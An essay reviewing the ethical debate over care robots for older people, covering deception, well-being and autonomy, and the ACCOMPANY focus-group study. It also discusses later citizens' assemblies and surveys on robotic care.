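The evidence that robot pets themselves relieve loneliness is weaker. In one experiment that the Sharkeys discuss, people in long-term care became less lonely after sessions with a real dog or a robot dog, and the two worked about equally well. But the control group got no visits. The Sharkeys point out that someone in solitary confinement might also benefit from a robot. A fairer test would compare the robot with a person who sat and chatted, or held the resident's hand.

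Sorell and Draper addressed deception directly in 2017. According to Sharkey and Sharkey's *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2020), Sorell and Draper hold that deception requires someone to create a false belief intentionally. On their view, Paro's makers deceive nobody, because Paro can comfort people who do not think it is a real seal. They consider deception wrong when the deceiver manipulates someone for the deceiver's own benefit.

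The Sharkeys disagree that deception requires intention. Some people with dementia come to believe that a baby doll is a real baby, and may give up their bed for it. The Sharkeys say these people are deceived, even though the manufacturer only meant to make a toy. They would judge a deception by its likely effects, such as relatives visiting less because they think the robot provides enough company, or an older person confiding in a machine that passes on what she says.

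The Sharkeys have the stronger argument here, because someone who knows that Paro isn't a real seal can still be deceived about whether it has feelings. Hardly anyone would take the Care-O-bot for a human being, but its user might well come to think that it worries about her, and its designers gave it a face to signal "worry". Still, this false belief is only a risk, since the robot can provide presence without it. The users Sorell and Draper have in mind are mentally competent and can learn what the face means.

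The two sides still disagree about how much comfort a robot can give to someone who has no false beliefs about it. The Sparrows think it can give very little. A study could test this by recording what people believe about their robot as well as how lonely they are, and by giving the comparison group some human company. If people with accurate beliefs benefited as much as people with false ones, the objection from deception would lose most of its force against using a robot for its presence.

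### Is it enough that the user chooses?

Sparrow sets deception aside and returns to the all-robot nursing home that the Sparrows imagined in 2006. In the new version, it is a windowless building between two factories, with screens that show parks and gardens. Relatives "visit" through a telepresence robot. The residents chat and laugh with their robot companions and seem happy, though nobody else has entered the building for five years.

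Sparrow thinks this would be a dystopia even if the residents were happier than they would be with overworked human staff. Happiness cannot be all that matters, since it would be wrong to care for people by keeping them on a morphine drip. Getting what we want is not enough either, because some desires are trivial and others are adaptive preferences, which people form by lowering their hopes to suit their circumstances. Sparrow therefore favours an objective list, on which some things, such as health and friendship, make a life better whether or not the person wants them.

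Two items on the list matter most here. *Recognition* means having relationships in which others acknowledge us as particular people and valued members of a community, as when an official treats us politely. *Respect* means having our ends count equally with other people's, as when we get a vote in decisions that affect us. Sparrow holds that only people can provide either, because machines have no inner life and do not share our vulnerability.

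One could question that last step. In a post for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher argues that we never have direct access to anyone's inner life, only to their behaviour, so a robot that behaved just as a good carer does could fill the same role. He accepts that this is unlikely soon, and relies more on the idea that robots can often complement human relationships. The Sparrows would presumably answer that we want to be loved, not just to receive behaviour that looks like love.

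Sparrow calls autonomy the most plausible argument for care robots, and cites Sorell and Draper for it. Someone might reasonably prefer a machine's help with bathing to a stranger's, or accept a robot to stay in her own home. But Sparrow thinks the argument is weaker than it looks, for three reasons.

One objection is that an older person loses recognition even if she freely chooses a robot carer. On an objective list theory of well-being, her own view of her interests does not settle whether she is better off. Sorell and Draper can accept this. They defend her right to decide, including the right to make mistakes, and Sparrow himself says that other people show her respect when they honour her choice. The loss of recognition is a reason to offer her something better, but not to take the robot away.

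Sparrow's next point, that people choose from the options they have, is harder for Sorell and Draper to answer. If governments put money into robots instead of better wages for care workers, older people may have to choose between a robot and going without help. Most would take the robot and many would learn to be content with it, but that would not justify the failure to offer an alternative. Better pay is a real alternative in Japan, where care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. Designers can use Sorell and Draper's framework to decide how a robot should treat its user, but it barely addresses whether she would have wanted the robot if a good carer had been available.

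Adaptive preferences are also a problem for the Sparrows, who proposed in 2006 that older people's informed agreement should decide where robots belong. If poor care has taught people to expect little, it may distort their answers in a poll as much as their choices at home. The best remedy is probably to ask people who have seen good examples of both human and robot care.

The remaining objection is about power. A robot that helps with daily life depends on many decisions about which activities matter, and engineers, officials and companies make those decisions for people who are often isolated and have little influence. Sorell and Draper share some of this concern, but they defend the empathic mask, which gives designers the kind of power Sparrow objects to.

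Sorell and Draper never properly replied to Sparrow's paper. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, mention it once, in a survey of the literature, and reverse its argument. They write that Sparrow wants designers to promote happiness rather than "seemingly objective measures of welfare". Sparrow argues that objective welfare matters even when people are happy without it, so what older people say they want cannot settle the question. This challenges the method of Draper and Sorell's own study, which asked older people and their carers what they thought.

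## What older people and carers said

Draper and Sorell carried out their study for ACCOMPANY and published it online in December 2016 and in print in 2017. They wanted to know whether people who might live or work with a care robot would also put autonomy first, and whether these people would raise values missing from the 2014 framework. The participants did not see the framework beforehand.

The researchers held 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and Britain. They put older people, informal carers (unpaid relatives and friends) and formal carers (people trained and paid to give care) in separate groups.

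| | Older people | Informal carers | Formal carers |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 19 in 3 groups | 15 in 3 groups | 18 in 3 groups |
| Netherlands | 10 in 2 groups | 11 in 2 groups | 14 in 2 groups |
| Britain | 26 in 4 groups | 4 in 1 group | 6 in 1 group |
| Total | 55 in 9 groups | 30 in 6 groups | 38 in 6 groups |

The older people were aged 62 to 95, and several had cared for someone themselves. Jenkins and Draper (2015) explain in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* that most participants came from panels ACCOMPANY had already set up, and that some had taken part in its earlier sessions.

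### The four scenarios

Every group discussed the same four invented cases. The most complicated is about Louis, who is 75 and determined to stay in his own home. An old accident left him with a weak leg, and he finds it increasingly hard to get out of his chair and walk with his sticks. Two of his sons live in the same town, and his daughters-in-law bring him food, help him clean and do his laundry. His Care-O-bot supports him when he stands up, and he can call it if he falls. He also uses it to send his blood pressure to his doctor and to play poker online in the evenings.

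Louis falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help. Recently, he lay on the cold floor for several hours, could not reach the toilet and developed a bladder infection. He spent several days in bed while his daughters-in-law took turns staying with him, and they found out about his poker, at which he often loses. They have taken away his sticks to make him use a walking frame, and they want the robot to block the poker site and alert them as soon as he falls. Louis says that his money is his own business and that he doesn't want them rushing round every time he falls.

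The other cases are simpler. Marie, 78, needs to move about because she has leg ulcers, but she ignores the robot's suggestions, has it fetch her drinks and tells her nurse that she is walking more. Frank, 89, talks to his one remaining friend once a month about fishing, and resists his daughter's idea of having the robot encourage him to join an online fishing forum. Nina, 70, has been so rude since her stroke that two cleaners refuse to work for her, and her robot will not help until she says please and thank you.

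### Compromise, and who gives way

The groups mostly treated the cases as practical problems and looked for a solution that gave each side something. Older people tended to suggest compromises, informal carers relied on persuasion, and formal carers talked about negotiating. One older person thought Frank's daughter could show him "just a taste" of the forum and stop if he didn't like it. A Dutch care worker wanted Marie to be able to change the times of her walks.

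If no compromise worked, the older people generally thought the householder's wishes should prevail. Informal carers accepted that they might have to give in. Formal carers also accepted that they could not force anyone, but they conceded the least. One of them imagined telling Louis that if he would not let the robot report his falls, "we can't support you staying at home any more". This is harsh negotiation, since Louis would have to accept the reports or leave his home. Formal carers also pointed out that they had to divide their time fairly among their clients.

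All three kinds of participant agreed with Sorell and Draper that age alone is no reason to take decisions away from someone. They also usually put autonomy ahead of the other values. But some had more practical reasons than Sorell and Draper did. *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People* (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, 2014) reports that formal carers tended to think forcing older people was pointless because it would fail, so perhaps they would have approved of force if it worked.

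Participants were also surprisingly tolerant of trickery. One person in France suggested pretending to press the wrong button on the robot, so that Frank would come across the forum as if by chance. Draper and Sorell call this general approach "autonomy-promoting paternalism", because Frank would learn what the forum was like and could still refuse it. But a man of forty might well resent his family tricking him like this, and the argument from equal adulthood implies that Frank is entitled to resent it too.

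### Falls

The groups departed furthest from prioritising autonomy when they discussed Louis's falls. In every group, most participants thought the robot should summon help even against his wishes. Few wanted an alarm every time he fell. The most common suggestion was to give him time to get up first, and a Dutch care worker proposed an alarm after he had been in the same spot for ten minutes. On this view, Louis could choose, within narrow limits, how long the robot waited, and perhaps whom it called, but he could not turn the alarm off. The groups did not agree on how long the robot should wait.

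Many participants found it odd that a robot carer could be in the room and do nothing, and some pictured it as a person standing idly by. People would probably not blame an alarm pendant in the same way. The robot's presence, which Sorell and Draper count in its favour, may therefore make others less willing to let its user take risks.

Under the groups' rule, the robot calls someone only if Louis stays down after a fall. The 2014 paper had left unclear which falls a robot should report. An engineer could build such a robot, but it would also override a competent man on the floor who says he would rather keep trying to get up. The 2014 framework might allow that after several hours, when he risks serious harm, but it is harder to see how it could after ten minutes.

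### Poker and the family

Participants were more willing to let Louis lose his money. Many said it was his to spend, though others wanted limits to keep him out of debt. Some justified blocking the gambling site by comparing the robot to a nurse, who would not suggest a game of poker, but said Louis was free to find another way to gamble.

Participants often thought of the robot as a servant when they wanted it to obey and as a health worker when they wanted it to refuse. Draper and colleagues suggest giving each robot one clearly defined role, which might mean several simpler machines in a home instead of one that does everything.

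Jenkins and Draper report that some formal carers suspected the family of protecting its inheritance. Some older people were more sympathetic to the family, because they thought Louis's children would have to deal with the consequences if he ran up debts. People in all three kinds of group also thought that his sons should handle these matters rather than his daughters-in-law, mainly because the sons were his blood relatives. This preference would give less say to the people who do most of the work, and it shows that people's views about who may interfere depend partly on kinship, which is not one of the six values.

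### Nagging, refusing and replacing people

Carers tended to expect older people to reject a robot. The older people had some misgivings, mostly about particular things the robot did, but they were more positive than the carers predicted. However, many of them belonged to panels helping a robotics project, so they may have been more open to robots than other people their age.

Participants generally welcomed reminders to take medicine but disliked robots that tried to change people's habits. One older person in Birmingham called the repeated prompts to Marie "very Big Brother-ish". Some liked that a robot never gets tired, while others feared that it would wear Marie down until she obeyed. They also worried that she could become dehydrated if the robot refused to fetch her drinks.

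Opinions about Nina's robot differed by country. *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, by Draper, Sorell and colleagues, reports that the Dutch groups of older people valued politeness more, even towards a machine, and were more willing to let the robot encourage it. A British participant thought it infantilising to have to say please to a machine "like a three year old".

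All the groups were generally adamant that robots should not replace human contact. A Dutch participant who had spent whole days alone for more than eight years said "you can't replace that empty hole", even with a robot. This is only one comment, but it comes from the kind of person a robot's presence is supposed to help.

Participants also thought that robots could not replace carers, because only a human could coax someone to get up and patiently explain why she needed to. This was a reasonable view of the Care-O-bot, but it is less convincing for machines that talk fluently. The objection that robots should not replace human contact does not depend on whether robots can coax or explain.

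Even a fluent robot could persuade people in the wrong way. Draper and Sorell criticise the "let's do it together" approach, which ACCOMPANY tended to use when a user resisted a prompt. Offering a woman an arm helps if she won't walk in the park because she is afraid of tripping, but if she doesn't like walking in the rain, offering to get wet with her does not address her reason and treats her refusal like a child's.

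### What Draper and Sorell changed

Draper and Sorell kept the six values and still gave autonomy priority, but conceded that safety might be "more significant than we had previously supposed". They now accept that a robot should raise the alarm when the threat to safety is significant, and apply this to missed medicine as well as falls. In 2014 they had preferred a house that alerted a competent householder and let her decide.

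Draper and Sorell also give carers a larger role than the 2014 paper did, which generally put the burden of proof on carers who wanted a say. They now argue that informal carers' interests should play some part in the negotiations before a robot arrives, unless the robot can do everything those carers do. In their view, the more a person depends on others, the more reason she has to avoid needing extra help, but this does not entitle relatives to stop her spending money they would otherwise inherit.

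Jenkins and Draper go further, saying that carers' interests should sometimes take precedence. They consider Louis's interest in online poker trivial compared with his carers' interest in not inheriting his debts. They may be right about the debts, but if other people can decide which of his pleasures are trivial, he loses some of the authority over his own goals that the framework was meant to protect.

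The most practical addition is an agreement made before the robot arrives. Participants had often assumed that Marie accepted the robot on certain terms and should keep to them. Draper and Sorell propose that the housing or health authority providing the robot should explain its purpose, ideally in person, discuss which functions would be useful, and tell the user how she can refuse or stop cooperating. She might have a trial period with the robot before these options take effect, and another without it, so that she knows what she would be giving up. If she repeatedly broke the agreement, the authority would discuss the evidence with her and might take the robot away.

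The 2014 paper left open whether a woman who had agreed to make her own tea could change her mind. On this view, she can, but she may lose the robot. Draper and colleagues compare her to someone who accepts a car on condition that they give the neighbours lifts. They do not think the condition is coercive, as long as the goals are reasonable and she understood them in advance.

The comparison works only if Marie can manage without the robot. One older participant in Britain thought she should pay some attention to the robot because she had chosen it, but assumed that nobody had told her to accept it or go into care. An informal carer in Britain wanted users to sign an agreement to have the robot "instead of going into a care home". An agreement signed on those terms would show much less about what the user wanted. Marie would also have a reason to recover slowly if the authority took the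 robot back once she had recovered, as a hospital takes back crutches.

The agreement would normally let the user veto sharing her data with particular people or groups. Older participants were fairly relaxed about health professionals seeing the robot's records, but less so about relatives seeing them. One Dutch care worker liked the idea that patients "cannot cheat" when a robot sends in their measurements. Draper and Sorell reply that professionals should not use the records to check a patient's honesty without her consent, so Marie could go on misleading her nurse, as patients without robots can.

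Some formal carers feared that the robot would spy on them too. Draper and Sorell think it may legitimately record poor care, but this conflicts with their suggestion that users might be able to pause the monitoring for short periods, because an abusive carer could force the user to pause it.

### How good a test was it?

Draper and Sorell report that participants recognised all six values and raised no entirely new ones. This is weak support for the list, because they had written the scenarios to bring out conflicts between those values, which they admit "will almost certainly have biased the results". They also looked for the six values when they analysed the transcripts. Even so, kinship and fairness between clients came up, and these arguably belong on a longer list.

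The result on falls is more convincing because it went against what the researchers had argued. But it cannot show how common the view is among older people in general, because Draper and Sorell deliberately did not count opinions. They say quantitative research would be needed to establish how far the findings apply elsewhere. They also left out homes with more than one user and robots that express affection, which might have prompted different concerns.

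In 2006 the Sparrows had proposed a more demanding test, a deliberative poll. The organisers bring together a statistically representative sample of a community, give its members time to question experts, and usually ask them to vote at the end. The Sparrows wanted older people to hear from critics of care robots as well as from roboticists. Participants would compare robots with plausible alternatives, such as better-funded human care or fewer hours of it, rather than with nothing. The Sparrows thought such a poll was highly unlikely to endorse most of the proposed uses of robots.

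The focus groups did not test this prediction, because nobody asked the participants whether they would rather have spent the money on a human carer. In every scenario the robot was already in the home, and the participants discussed how it should behave.

### Citizens' assemblies and surveys since

Nobody appears to have held the poll the Sparrows wanted, but two German citizens' assemblies came fairly close. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' declaration on robotics in geriatric care* describes a 2024 conference in Potsdam. The organisers invited 3,500 randomly selected residents and chose 25 of those willing to come, with a mix of ages and occupations. Over three weekends, they questioned experts and could try out robots. The participants' 20 demands included a right to good care for everyone, whether or not they accept a robot, and a ban on using robots as a substitute for human care.

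However, the Potsdam group also thought it necessary to advance the use of social robots, including in people's homes, and hoped they would give carers more time for individual support. This view is more favourable than the Sparrows predicted, though the participants accepted the condition that mattered most to the Sparrows. But the group was 25 people of various ages from one city, not a representative sample of older people, and they did not vote on whether to fund robots or more staff.

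A larger assembly met in North Rhine-Westphalia from April to June 2026. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*, its 78 members, chosen by lot, favoured the widespread use of robots in nursing homes to relieve staff. They also wanted more communal housing and neighbourhood projects. The state parliament had asked them how digital progress and AI could support a self-determined life in old age, which presupposed that technology would help.

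A Japanese survey by Bertrand Achou and colleagues comes closest to offering the choice the Sparrows wanted. Cowen (2026) reproduces its summary in *Do the elderly prefer robotic care?* The researchers asked 4,314 people aged 55 to 75 to choose between two otherwise identical nursing homes. People provided all the care in one, while in the other, robots and information technology provided a substantial share of either communication, monitoring or help with moving about, which the researchers assigned at random. About 65% preferred the home with robots, and on average respondents would pay 8% more than the usual fee for it.

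This is evidence against the Sparrows' prediction, since the respondents could have chosen human care. But robots were most popular for help with moving about and least popular for communication, where the Sparrows' objection is strongest. Respondents were also choosing between two homes described as otherwise identical, whereas the Sparrows fear that a home with robots would cut its staff.

Results from other surveys vary with the question. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* describes Japanese research that found people broadly open to home-care robots if they could count on privacy, safety and trust. Hale (2026), in *People are warming up to robots at work*, reports that trust remains low for jobs that require empathy and human caregiving, and that most people reject being cared for by a robot. A general question like this may make people think of a robot that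 does everything, whereas in the Japanese nursing-home survey, robots would help with one kind of care and people would do the rest. Many of its respondents were also imagining needs they might not have for another twenty years.
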